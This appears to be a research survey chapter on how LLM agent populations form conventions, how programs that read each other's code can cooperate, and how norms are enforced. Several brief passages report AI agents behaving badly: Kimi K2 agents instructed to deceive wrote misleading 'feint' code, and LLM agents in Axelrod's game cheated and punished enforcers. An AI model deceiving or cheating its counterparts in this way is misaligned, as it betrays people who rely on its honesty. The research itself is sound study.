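Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had language models play a version of the naming game. Each population consisted of 24 copies of one model. Agents were paired at random, and both agents in a pair simultaneously chose one of ten letters as a name. Each gained 100 points if their choices matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent saw the results of its own last five meetings, but its prompt didn't mention that it belonged to a population.

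Populations of all four models tested reached agreement. Those of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so by the fifteenth round of pairings, while those of the older Llama 2 took longer. In further tests with Llama 3, populations of up to 200 agents agreed at a similar speed, and populations that could choose from all 26 letters also reached agreement.

The populations often favoured one name even when single agents did not. When the only names were Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent with an empty memory chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is consistent with having no preference. Yet all 40 populations of Llama 3.1 settled on M, as did all 40 of Llama 3 and 36 of the 40 of Llama 2. Claude's populations split 26 to 14, which could be due to chance.

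The bias came from how agents responded to their memories. After one meeting, a Llama 3.1 agent almost always repeated a name that had matched and switched to its partner's name after a mismatch. These habits alone wouldn't produce agreement, because two mismatched agents that both switch just exchange names. But agents with longer histories favoured M. An agent that had played M and met Q, then played Q and met M, chose M next 85 per cent of the time. With the two names reversed, it chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. As a result, agents came across M more often, and each further match on M reinforced it.

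Flint Ashery and colleagues then added committed agents to populations that had already settled on Q or M. For each model, the table shows how many committed agents it took to overturn the name its populations favoured, and how many it took to overturn the other name.

| Model | Population | To overturn the favoured name | To overturn the other name |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3** | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
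| **Llama 3.1** | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| **Llama 2** | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Populations of Llama 3.1 abandoned the less favoured name without any dissenters. As in Young's model, one convention can be much harder to overturn than another, though here both names earned the same reward. Claude's 21 per cent is close to the result for people. The other figures vary widely, but so do estimates for human societies. Flint Ashery and colleagues cite studies that put the critical share at 30 to 40 per cent for gender conventions in company leadership and as low as 0.3 per cent for some changes in language and society.

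### Larger groups are more predictable

A follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), measured how four models responded to every possible memory of up to five meetings. The researchers used pairs of words with a social meaning. They then simulated agents with the same response probabilities, which made very large populations practical to study.

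Groups of three GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" 60 per cent of the time. The figure rose to 72 per cent for groups of 10, 98 per cent for groups of 100, and effectively 100 per cent for groups of 1,000. A word that gets ahead by luck can win in a small group, but luck averages out as groups grow, so a slight bias in the agents' responses decides the result.

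Interaction could even reverse a preference. Single Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". A test of one agent or a small group may therefore fail to predict what a large population will do. Each population consisted of copies of one model, so the results don't show what would happen in a population of different models.

### Whether the models were acting out a known result

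Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models may recognise the game from their training data and reproduce the result described there. They also considered the agreement trivial, because agents that match keep using the matching word.

In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues pointed out that different pairs first match on different names, so the population would never agree if every agent stuck to the first name that worked. They also asked the models whether each was facing one player or a whole population, and every answer was one player. Committed minorities changed the result, which they couldn't have done if the agents had been following a script that ended in a fixed convention.

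The reply makes it unlikely that the models were only repeating a known result, but it also means that they had a convention only in the weaker sense. Lewis's second condition requires agents to expect almost everyone to conform, and these agents didn't know of anyone besides their partner.

### Agreement without rewards

Another objection is that the prompt gave the agents a reason to coordinate. It called the task a "partnership game" and specified the points gained for a match and lost for a mismatch. Anagnou and Salge object more generally that researchers who supply the stakes in the prompt cannot find out what stakes the models already have from training.

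De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia studied groups of AI agents that got no reward for agreeing (*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority following beyond human scale*). Half the agents in a group started with one of two meaningless options and half with the other. At each step, one random agent saw a list of all the others' current choices and replied with the option it wanted to support. The agents had no memory, and the prompt didn't ask them to agree or follow the majority. It did call the others "friends", which might suggest a reason to agree, but the most capable models behaved much the same when the researchers reworded the prompt.

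In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 simulations, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. To explain the difference, De Marzo and colleagues measured how strongly each model followed the majority. Let *m* be the first option's lead as a share of the group, so that a 60:40 split gives *m* = 0.2. For nine of the ten models, the probability of choosing the first option was close to

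*P* = ½ [1 + tanh(*βm*)]

where tanh is a standard S-shaped function and *β* is the "majority force". Physicists use the same formula for a simple model of a magnet. With *β* = 1, an agent facing a 60:40 split joins the majority about 60 per cent of the time, so the majority doesn't grow. With *β* = 3.75, the agent joins it 82 per cent of the time, and the majority grows quickly.

Larger groups need a stronger majority force (*β*) to reach full agreement. When nearly everyone agrees, each agent still chooses the other option with a probability of about e^(−2*β*), so a group of *N* agents has about *N* × e^(−2*β*) dissenters. This number falls below one only if *β* exceeds ½ ln *N*, which is about 3.5 for 1,000 agents.

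In most models, *β* also fell as groups grew, so each model has a critical size beyond which agreement would take impractically long. De Marzo and colleagues estimated this size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, *β* was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they considered. The evidence at this size is thin because they timed only one run with 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents. All ten models date from 2024 or earlier.

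*Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, an AlphaGalileo press release on the study, compares these group sizes with the 150 to 200 people who can supposedly socialise effectively without rigid rules. The comparison is weak because each agent could see everyone's choice in a list. People coordinate through relationships, language, institutions and shared goals, as Öz (2026) notes in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*.

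The experiment shows that models can agree without being promised points, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. The agents saw the whole group's choices, so agents meeting in pairs might still need a reward to settle on a name. It is also doubtful that their agreement was a convention, even in the weaker sense, since no agent gained anything by matching the others. They may have learned from their training data to go along with a majority.

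Language models don't always agree, even when they have no reason to prefer one option to another. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) tested this in *Can AI Agents Agree?* by asking groups of agents to settle on a number. The groups could not do this reliably even when all the agents were honest, and larger groups did worse. In most failures, the group stalled or ran out of time. Choosing between two options when given a list of everyone's choices is probably easier.

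## Commitments that make an agent predictable

Agents without a convention can still coordinate if one of them makes its own behaviour easy to predict. On the narrow road, for example, if one car can only steer left and the other driver knows this, the other driver keeps left too and they pass safely. In matching pennies, however, a predictable player loses.

### Intentions, promises, threats and commitments

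An agent that states an intention reports what it currently plans to do, and can change its mind without breaking its word. When it promises, it undertakes to do something another agent wants, often on a condition, such as paying if goods are delivered. When it threatens, it undertakes to do something the other agent doesn't want, usually unless that agent complies. Promises and threats can both be empty, because when the time comes the agent may do better by not paying or not punishing. An agent can back up either one with a commitment, which is a binding restriction on its own future actions that others can rely on. Schelling pointed out that a promise burdens the agent when it succeeds and a threat burdens it when it fails, because those are the cases in which the agent has to carry it out.

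Schelling also argued that an agent can gain by giving up options. Suppose Anna and Ben play the prisoner's dilemma in turn, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and Ben sees Anna's choice before making his own. If she cooperates, he gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting, so he will defect. Anna foresees this and defects, Ben does the same, and each gets 1. Ben can promise to return her cooperation, but she has no reason to believe him. Now suppose Anna can verify that Ben has given up the option of defecting after she cooperates. She then gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so she cooperates. Ben can no longer get 5, but he gets 3 instead of 1.

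This works only if Anna learns of the restriction before she chooses and can be sure that it will hold. People often need outside help to meet these conditions. If a court fines Ben 3 points for breaking a contract, his payoff from defecting falls to 2, and cooperating becomes his best response. Dafoe and colleagues count such changes to payoffs among the ways institutions support cooperation. A software agent can also make a commitment credible by showing others the code that will make its decisions.

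### Programs that read each other

Ben's commitment works because Anna moves first. If they choose simultaneously, neither can respond to the other's action, but each can submit a program that reads the other program's code and then chooses an action. This setup is called a program game. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" for a pair of programs where neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

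Tennenholtz's example program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the other player's program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, each gets 3. If only one does, it defects against the other player, who then gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even though the players meet only once. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) reports that others had found the same solution as early as 1984.

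Readable code can also make many less equal deals enforceable, so the players still have to agree on which one to adopt. In episode *49* (Filan, 2026) of the podcast AXRP, Oesterheld gives an example in which one program always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60 per cent of the time, as long as each finds that the other is the agreed program. The first player then averages 1.8 and the second 3.8. The first player has no reason to submit a different program, because the second player's program would then always defect and leave the first with at most 1.

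Checking for exact copies is also fragile. An extra space in Ben's program makes it different from Anna's, and both defect. The same happens if Anna writes "if identical, cooperate; otherwise defect" and Ben writes "if different, defect; otherwise cooperate". *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that even a comment, which has no effect on what a program does, is enough to break the equilibrium. Players who can talk beforehand may agree on the exact text, but companies that write their programs independently are very unlikely to write the same text by chance.

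### Cooperation by mutual proof

A more robust program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how the other program's code is written. The obvious method is to run the other program and copy its action, but two programs that simulate each other never finish unless they have something like a reflective oracle.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. As long as its rules of proof never lead to a false conclusion, FairBot will never cooperate with a program that defects against it.

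When two FairBots meet, each seems to need a proof about the other before it can act, which looks like another endless loop. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, shows that it isn't. According to the theorem, if a system of proof can establish that a certain statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both programs cooperate":

1. Suppose the statement had a proof. That would also give a proof that each program cooperates.
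2. Each FairBot would find the proof about the other and cooperate, so the statement would be true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 follow from the code of the two programs, so the system can prove that the statement is true if it is provable.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove the statement. Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

Systems of this kind can't prove in general that whatever they prove is true. They can prove it for this statement because the programs make the statement true by acting on its proof. Spacing and choice of programming language don't affect the argument, so FairBots written by different programmers also cooperate.

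A small change in the rule can reverse the outcome. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. Two copies with enough time to search defect against each other, even though the rule sounds more trusting than FairBot's. The proof is the same as the one that two FairBots cooperate, with "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged. Outcomes can be hard to predict even with all the code. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) solved the open problem of what happens when this program meets a FairBot with a limited search, with a proof checked by computer.

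A real program has to stop searching for proofs at some point. Andrew Critch proved in 2019 that two FairBots still cooperate if each examines only proofs up to a certain length, provided the limits are high enough. With a very low limit, a program takes its default action. The more trusting program, limited to proofs of ten characters, can't prove that a program which always defects will defect, so it cooperates by default and gets 0.

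### Cooperation by simulation

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, found a simple way to keep two programs from simulating each other forever. With a small probability *ε*, Oesterheld's program cooperates without simulating the other program. Otherwise, it simulates the other program's response to it and copies that response. This resembles tit-for-tat, except that the program copies a simulated move instead of the other player's move from the previous round.

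Suppose Anna and Ben both submit this program. Anna's program will probably simulate Ben's, which will probably simulate Anna's, and so on. But each program in the chain has a chance *ε* of cooperating without running a simulation, so the probability of at least *n* simulations is (1 − *ε*)^*n*, which shrinks to zero as *n* grows. The chain therefore ends with probability one. The last program cooperates and all the others copy that, so both Anna's and Ben's programs cooperate.

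Let *D* be the expected number of simulations in a chain. With probability 1 − *ε*, the first program starts a simulation, and the simulated program is then in the same position as the first, with an expected *D* simulations still to come. So

*D* = (1 − *ε*)(1 + *D*), which gives *D* = (1 − *ε*)/*ε*

If *ε* is 0.05, the average depth is 19 simulations, and if *ε* is 0.01, it is 99. A smaller *ε* takes more computing but lets defectors gain less. A program that always defects gets 5 with probability *ε* and 1 otherwise. When *ε* is 0.05, that averages 1.2, compared with the 3 it could get by cooperating. With these payoffs, *ε* can be as high as one-third before defecting occasionally does better than always cooperating.

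FairBot and Oesterheld's program both cooperate with a program that always cooperates, though defecting would earn them 5 instead of 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would defect against a constant defector. The table shows what each program does when it meets others:

| Program | Exact copy | Copy with an extra space | Always cooperates | Always defects |
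|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Copy-checker** | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| **FairBot** | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| **PrudentBot** | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| **Oesterheld's program** | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates with probability *ε* |

Players don't have to agree on a method. Oesterheld proved that FairBot and the simulating program also cooperate with each other. PrudentBot also cooperates with both if it allows for the small chance that the simulating program cooperates with a defector.

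With more than two players, the number of simulations can grow exponentially. If there are three, each program has to simulate two others. When *ε* is 0.05, each simulation then starts 1.9 new ones on average, and the tenth level alone would contain about 600. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, solves this by giving all the simulations the same list of random numbers, so that they all stop at the same point. This requires the players to share a source of random numbers and agree on how to use it.

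### Language models that read and write strategies

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models can predict what a program will do from its code. They gave 12 models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the code didn't include the strategies' names, and 84 per cent when meaningless text replaced nearly all the names in the code. Strategies that involve chance were harder to predict. The test doesn't cover how a strategy responds to defection, which is what a partner most needs to know. Tit-for-tat and a program that always cooperates both pass as cooperative, although a defector can keep exploiting only the second.

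In a second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs for ten successive matches, and before each match they saw the opponent's previous program. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped. Only the deceptive agents often wrote feints, meaning code designed mainly to mislead its reader, but they didn't earn much more than their opponents.

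In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs analysed the opponent's code most in the first match. In later matches they relied mainly on the history of play, and they became simpler as the agents turned to variants of tit-for-tat. Each match had ten rounds, so the agents could reward and punish each other without reading any code. The experiment therefore does not show whether language models would use readable code to cooperate in a single round, where program equilibrium makes the most difference.

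### When code does not reveal behaviour

A program can look cooperative and still defect. Oesterheld told Filan about an early tournament in which many programs just checked whether the opponent's code contained a particular word. As Oesterheld remembers it, the winning program contained such words but defected anyway. This trick would not have worked on FairBot, but FairBot needs programs simple enough to prove things about. According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, a proof may be difficult or impossible to find if the other program is a large neural network. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models to interpret other agents' code approximately, which gives up the certainty of a proof. None of these methods helps if the owner runs a different program from the one they published.

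Owners may also have good reasons to keep their code secret. Trading firms, for instance, would lose money if rivals could predict their programs. Duclaux and colleagues study partial disclosure, where each program receives only probabilities for which program it is facing. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, the more the programs could find out about each other, the more cooperation an equilibrium could sustain. Partial information may therefore be enough for some cooperation.

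### When commitments collide

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, describe a game in which two people's AI assistants choose a time for a meeting. The two people meet only if both assistants choose the same slot:

| | Second chooses slot 1 | Second chooses slot 2 | Second chooses slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First chooses slot 1** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
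| **First chooses slot 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **First chooses slot 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the first assistant visibly commits to slot 1, the second does best to accept it, and the payoffs are 3 and 1. But the second could commit to slot 2 in the same way. Each therefore has a reason to commit first, perhaps before it knows much about the other. If both commit at once to different slots, they don't meet and both get 0.

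A more flexible program can avoid this, but only by being exploitable. Suppose the second assistant's program chooses slot 1 if the other program is "always slot 1", and otherwise chooses slot 2. It never collides with a rigid opponent, but a first player who expects this program will submit "always slot 1" and get 3. The first player will do the same if they think the flexible program is more than one-third likely and the only other possibility is "always slot 2", because "always slot 1" then earns more than 1 on average and no other program can. If the second player reasons the same way, both submit rigid programs and get 0, even though each program could read the other's code.

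Commitments to fairness can conflict too. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, an AI system might refuse unfair offers on principle so that others can't exploit it, while its counterpart has a different idea of what is fair. People differ on this. In experiments with the ultimatum game, average offers from Western university students were usually 42 to 48 per cent of the money, but average offers in 15 small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 per cent. A responder committed to refusing anything below 40 per cent would turn down a typical offer from some of those societies, and both sides would get nothing.

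### Renegotiation

DiGiovanni and colleagues propose adding a renegotiation step to each program. A renegotiation program has a default, such as "always slot 1", and a rule for replacing bad outcomes with better ones. When it meets another renegotiation program, it computes the outcome the two defaults would produce. If both programs' rules replace that outcome with the same better one, they carry out the replacement. Otherwise each follows its default. In the meeting game, both rules might replace every mismatch with slot 3, so two programs with mismatched defaults would get 1 each instead of 0.

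Being willing to renegotiate doesn't weaken the first player's position when the other side gives way, since the first player still gets 3. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, if players don't expect others to punish them for being willing to renegotiate, they should always be willing to do so at least up to the point where each gets the lowest payoff it could have in any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. In the meeting game, this lowest payoff is 1 for each player.

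The guarantee is modest, and it may make rigid demands more common. A player with this guarantee loses nothing by insisting on its favourite slot, so both may insist every time and get a total of 2 when they could have had 4. The proofs also assume that players can read each other's code precisely and recognise renegotiation programs. DiGiovanni and colleagues leave weaker assumptions to future work.

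Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, study a related kind of commitment, which replaces a game with one that has the same structure but better payoffs. Players should expect to play the new game just as they would have played the old one, so they can agree that it is better for everyone without agreeing on how either game would go. Suppose two countries would fight over territory worth 10 to each, the first would win with probability 0.6, and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 3. War is then worth 3 to the first country and 1 to the second. Replacing the war with a lottery at the same odds would raise those values to 6 and 4.

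### Building compatible systems in advance

Developers could also prevent collisions before their systems meet. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that they could agree on how to train their systems to bargain, for example, or build a single system together. Developers may find it easier to reach an agreement now than their systems would later, because they don't yet know which terms would favour whom, but can all see the value of avoiding conflict. An agreement on compatible features would also be largely self-enforcing, because a developer that broke it would make its own system more likely to clash with others.

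The developers still face a version of the meeting game if each prefers a different standard. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes its analysis as a first attempt, based on a simple model. Joint design and renegotiation remain untested on AI systems from rival developers. One way to start would be to require developers to test each new system against existing ones in a closed environment. Later developers would then adapt their systems to the earliest ones, but this would give every developer a reason to release first.

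## Norms and who enforces them

Agents who deal with strangers often can't show each other their code or sign a contract. People in this position still wait their turn in queues and return lost wallets, even when they could gain by doing otherwise, partly because they follow norms. Bicchieri (2006), in *The Grammar of Society*, defines a social norm by what people expect of one another and how those expectations change what they want to do.

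### What makes a rule a norm

A rule is a social norm in a population if enough members know that it applies to a certain kind of situation and prefer to follow it there as long as they expect enough others to follow it and believe that enough others think they should. Some people conform only if they also expect sanctions, which are penalties for breaking the rule. Others conform without sanctions because they find it reasonable that people expect them to follow the rule.

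Bicchieri reserves the term "social norm" for situations in which interests partly conflict, such as the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the payoffs are 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for defecting against a cooperator, who gets 0. An agent with a norm of cooperation might dislike betraying a cooperator so much that the 5 is worth only 0.5 to it. If the other agent cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating earns 3*p* and defecting earns 0.5*p* + (1 − *p*), so cooperating is better when *p* is above 2/7, or about 29 per cent. Two agents like this are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma but have two equilibria, as in the stag hunt, and each cooperates only as long as it expects the other to. Bicchieri uses this to explain why cooperation in repeated experiments often starts high and drops quickly once a few players defect.

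A norm can exist even where nobody seems to be following it. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull described the Ik, a starving group of hunter-gatherers, as repairing leaky roofs at night so that neighbours couldn't offer help and expect a favour in return. They also hunted alone and in secret so they wouldn't have to share the catch. They avoided situations where the norm of reciprocity applied rather than break it.

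### Convention, habit, law and morality

A convention such as keeping left serves each driver's own interest once the others keep left, so it can last without sanctions. But a norm often requires people to give something up. The same kind of rule, such as a dress code, can be either, depending on how people treat it. In an office with a dress-down Friday, someone who wears a suit comes to no harm. In a Los Angeles gang, clothes may be a sign of loyalty, and members punish anyone who ignores the dress code.

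Shared habits can look like norms because people also expect others to follow them. Nearly everyone in Pittsburgh wears a coat in winter and expects everyone else to do the same. But they would still wear coats if the others stopped, so their preference for wearing one doesn't depend on what they expect others to do.

Laws carry formal penalties, while people enforce norms through gossip, disapproval or exclusion, if at all. Laws and norms can conflict. Bicchieri describes a culture in which bribing officials is illegal and many people privately condemn it, yet bribery is widespread and tolerated. Knowing the law, or even what a person privately believes is right, would not be enough to predict whether they will pay a bribe.

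Personal morality, unlike a social norm, is unconditional, at least in principle. Someone horrified by killing won't kill, whether or not others do. Honesty is harder to classify, because a person who always tells the truth may never have considered whether they would still do so among habitual liars. If they wouldn't, honesty is a social norm for them, even if it feels like a moral conviction.

### Why each agent leaves punishment to others

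Sanctions can leave norm-breakers worse off, but somebody has to impose them. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thoni and Gachter, 2008) used a public-goods game that rewards free riding. Four players each receive 20 tokens and choose how many to put into a common project. Each token in the project returns 0.4 tokens to every player, including those who contributed nothing. If all four contribute everything, each ends up with 32 tokens. If one keeps everything and the others contribute everything, the free rider ends up with 44 and the others with 24 each. Whatever the others do, a player loses 0.6 tokens for every token contributed, so self-interested players contribute nothing and end up with 20 each.

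Now suppose players can pay to punish one another, and each token spent takes three from the target. The free rider gained 12 tokens by not contributing, so the others have to spend five between them to make free riding unprofitable. That leaves the free rider with 44 − 15 = 29. If one contributor pays the whole cost, that contributor is left with 19, while the other two still have 24 each.

In a single round, the punisher gets nothing back. If the game continues and the free rider reforms, each of the other three gains 8 tokens a round, so the punisher soon recovers the cost. But the two who didn't pay to punish gain just as much. Each player would rather leave the punishing to someone else, so punishment has its own free-rider problem.

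### Axelrod's norms game

In 1986 Robert Axelrod, who had run the tournaments that tit-for-tat won, simulated this problem with 20 agents. Each agent had two traits, boldness and vengefulness, with values between 0 and 1. A round went as follows:

1. Each agent got one chance to defect. It knew how likely each of the others was to see it, and defected if its boldness was higher than that probability.
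2. A defector gained 3, and every other agent lost 1.
3. An agent that saw a defection punished it with a probability equal to its own vengefulness. This cost the punisher 2 and the defector 9.

After four rounds, agents with unusually high scores left two copies, those with unusually low scores left none, and the rest left one. The copies sometimes contained random changes.

Axelrod ran the simulation five times for 100 generations each. The results varied widely, but he concluded that the norm against defection would usually collapse. Punishing defectors lowers an agent's own score while benefiting everyone, so vengefulness declines. Once few agents punish, the agents most willing to risk defecting do best.

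Axelrod then added a metanorm, a rule that agents must also punish those who see a defection and don't punish it. Any other agent might notice the failure to punish and, with a probability equal to its vengefulness, give up 2 points to make the agent responsible lose 9. This time the norm became established in all five runs.

### How robust the metanorm is

Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt both of Axelrod's simulations and ran each 1,000 times for up to a million generations. Axelrod was right about the first game. In the metanorms game, the norm was almost always in place after 100 generations, but it usually collapsed in the long run.

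The norm collapses because very timid agents defect only when they are very unlikely to be seen. An agent that sees such a defection and ignores it is also unlikely to be caught, so it avoids the loss that comes with punishing. Agents then become less vengeful and eventually bolder. Surprisingly, Galan and Izquierdo prevented this by raising the reward for defecting from 3 to 10. Agents then defected often enough for others to catch those who failed to punish, and the norm survived in almost all runs.

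The original result also depends on extreme penalties. In one round, an agent could gain 3 by defecting but lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish others. When Galan and Izquierdo divided by ten both the penalty for failing to punish and what agents lose by imposing it, the norm quickly collapsed. They considered the smaller penalties more realistic because people may complain to someone who is late for a meeting but seldom criticize colleagues who don't complain. The norm also collapsed sooner under three other reasonable ways of choosing which agents to copy.

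Axelrod also assumes that a single trait determines how readily an agent punishes defectors and how readily it punishes agents that fail to punish defectors. If these two tendencies could vary separately, agents that obeyed the norm but left enforcement to others would probably take over. Punishing non-punishers solves the enforcement problem only if something keeps agents punishing them.

Language models can also sustain metanorms, but they may instead punish those who enforce a norm. Anagnou and Salge describe a 2024 experiment by Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami in which agents based on language models played a version of Axelrod's game. When the prompts made the agents very bold and very vengeful, nearly all of them cheated in two of the ten runs and punished those who punished cheating.

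### When people punish cooperators

People do this too. Herrmann and colleagues had 1,120 students in 16 cities play ten rounds of the public-goods game with punishment and ten without. The groups stayed the same throughout, but nobody knew who had punished them. The table shows average contributions, out of 20 tokens, in four of the cities.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
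| **Boston** | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| **Melbourne** | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| **Muscat** | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| **Athens** | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Without punishment, contributions fell over time almost everywhere. Punishment kept them stable, but at very different levels, and in five of the 16 cities it made no significant difference to the average. In Boston and Melbourne, students punished almost only those who had contributed less than they had. In Muscat and Athens, they also spent a lot on punishing people who had contributed as much or more, which Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment. Students contributed less in cities where there was more of it.

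Revenge is a likely motive for antisocial punishment. Students who had been punished in one round spent more on antisocial punishment in the next, perhaps because they assumed the high contributors had punished them. Antisocial punishment was also more common in countries where the rule of law was weaker and where more people thought tax evasion or fare dodging could be justified.

These are correlations, and the cause could run either way. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* (2024) notes that antisocial punishment may keep cooperation low. In its prisoner's dilemma experiment, raising the share of cooperators led to more antisocial punishment, the opposite of the pattern across countries.

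### Whether punishment is worth its cost

Even when punishment increases contributions, it may leave the group poorer, because both the punisher and the punished lose tokens. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, tested this with 7,100 people in 360 versions of the game, arranged in pairs that differed only in whether players could punish. On average, punishment raised contributions from 73 to 80 per cent of what players had. But earnings fell from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everyone contributes fully. In a smaller set of follow-up games, earnings fell from 0.72 to 0.68, a drop that could just about be due to chance.

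The effect of punishment on earnings varied widely around the average. In one follow-up setting, punishment cut earnings from 0.72 to 0.40, and in another it raised them from 0.63 to 0.81. The best single predictor of punishment's effect was whether players could talk to each other. Other features mattered in combination. For example, how much a longer game helped depended on whether players could communicate.

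Communication may help because it lets people share the work of punishing. *Cultural evolution in the laboratory* (Baum and Richerson, 2025) describes experiments in which groups of ten students could send messages, and punishment worked better when more of them took part. Each group passed on advice or some of its members to the next, and successive groups became better at punishing defectors together.

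Paying the punishers, another possible remedy, can make matters worse. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* (2025) reports experiments in which one person divided money and an outsider could punish that person. People shared less when the outsider profited from punishing. This effect disappeared when the outsider could punish only those who had kept everything. People apparently have less reason to be fair if someone may profit from punishing them anyway.

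People who punish others at their own expense mostly don't seem to be trying to get ahead. In *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment* (2026), fewer people punished to get ahead than punished only to avoid ending up with less than the other person.

### Almost any rule can last

In 1992 the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson argued that punishment can stabilise cooperation "or anything else". Suppose a group requires each member to throw away 4 tokens every round and takes 12 from anyone who refuses. A designated member must spend 4 tokens to impose that penalty or lose 12 for failing to do so, and the same applies to punishing that failure. Everyone obeys because losing 4 tokens is better than losing 12, and designated members punish for the same reason. As long as nobody refuses, nobody spends tokens on punishment, and the rule survives even though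 every member would be 4 tokens better off each round without it.

This explains why a rule can last once enough people enforce it, but not how it became established. The first few enforcers in a group where no one else punishes would face the same problem as Axelrod's vengeful agents. Boyd and Richerson argue that chance and history determine which rules take hold, so different groups end up enforcing different customs.

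A harmful rule may not need real supporters. Bicchieri gives the example of a community where many women dislike wearing a veil. If each woman takes the others' veils as a sign of religious conviction, she will believe they expect her to wear one too. So they all conform, and each sees the others' conformity as further proof of their conviction.

Boyd and Richerson also argued that competition between groups favours good rules over bad ones. A group whose rules help it produce more or defend itself may grow, attract newcomers or serve as a model for its neighbours. A group that makes its members throw away tokens will tend to shrink or change its rules. Punishment helps this process by keeping groups different from one another.

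The reply is plausible for rules that greatly affect a group's success, if groups stay separate for long enough. It gives much less reason to expect that burdensome rules will disappear quickly, or that useless but easily followed rules will disappear at all. It also gives reason to expect that rules benefiting the group will survive regardless of how they affect outsiders.

### What pointless rules may be good for

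Many rules that people enforce, such as dress codes and greeting rituals, have no direct effect on anyone's welfare. Researchers call them silly rules. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2018 argument by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues that such rules help hold a system of norms together. A newcomer needs to know whether a group enforces its rules, but people seldom break the important ones in public. Silly rules give the newcomer more chances to see whether the group responds when a rule is broken.

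Suppose half of all groups are strict and punish 80 per cent of violations, while the other half punish 20 per cent. A newcomer who sees a group punish one violation can be 80 per cent sure that it is strict, and after three punished violations in a row, 98 per cent sure. Seeing three violations takes three years if people break only a serious rule, once a year, but about three weeks if they also break a dress code once a week.

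In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, pointless rules made groups more robust and quicker to adapt when members lost confidence in enforcement. Köster and colleagues found a related benefit in 2022 with agents that learned by trial and error as they foraged for berries, one kind of which was poisonous with a delayed effect. The agents learned to avoid the poisonous berries better when others punished those who ate them. They did better still when agents also punished eating a harmless kind, because this gave them more practice at enforcing rules.

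In Galan and Izquierdo's simulations, the norm lasted longer when agents broke it more often, because frequent small tests showed who enforced the rules. A pointless rule, such as a dress code, provides much the same information. But this helps only if the people who enforce the dress code would also act against theft, and if the information is worth the burden of following the rule.

### Language models as newcomers

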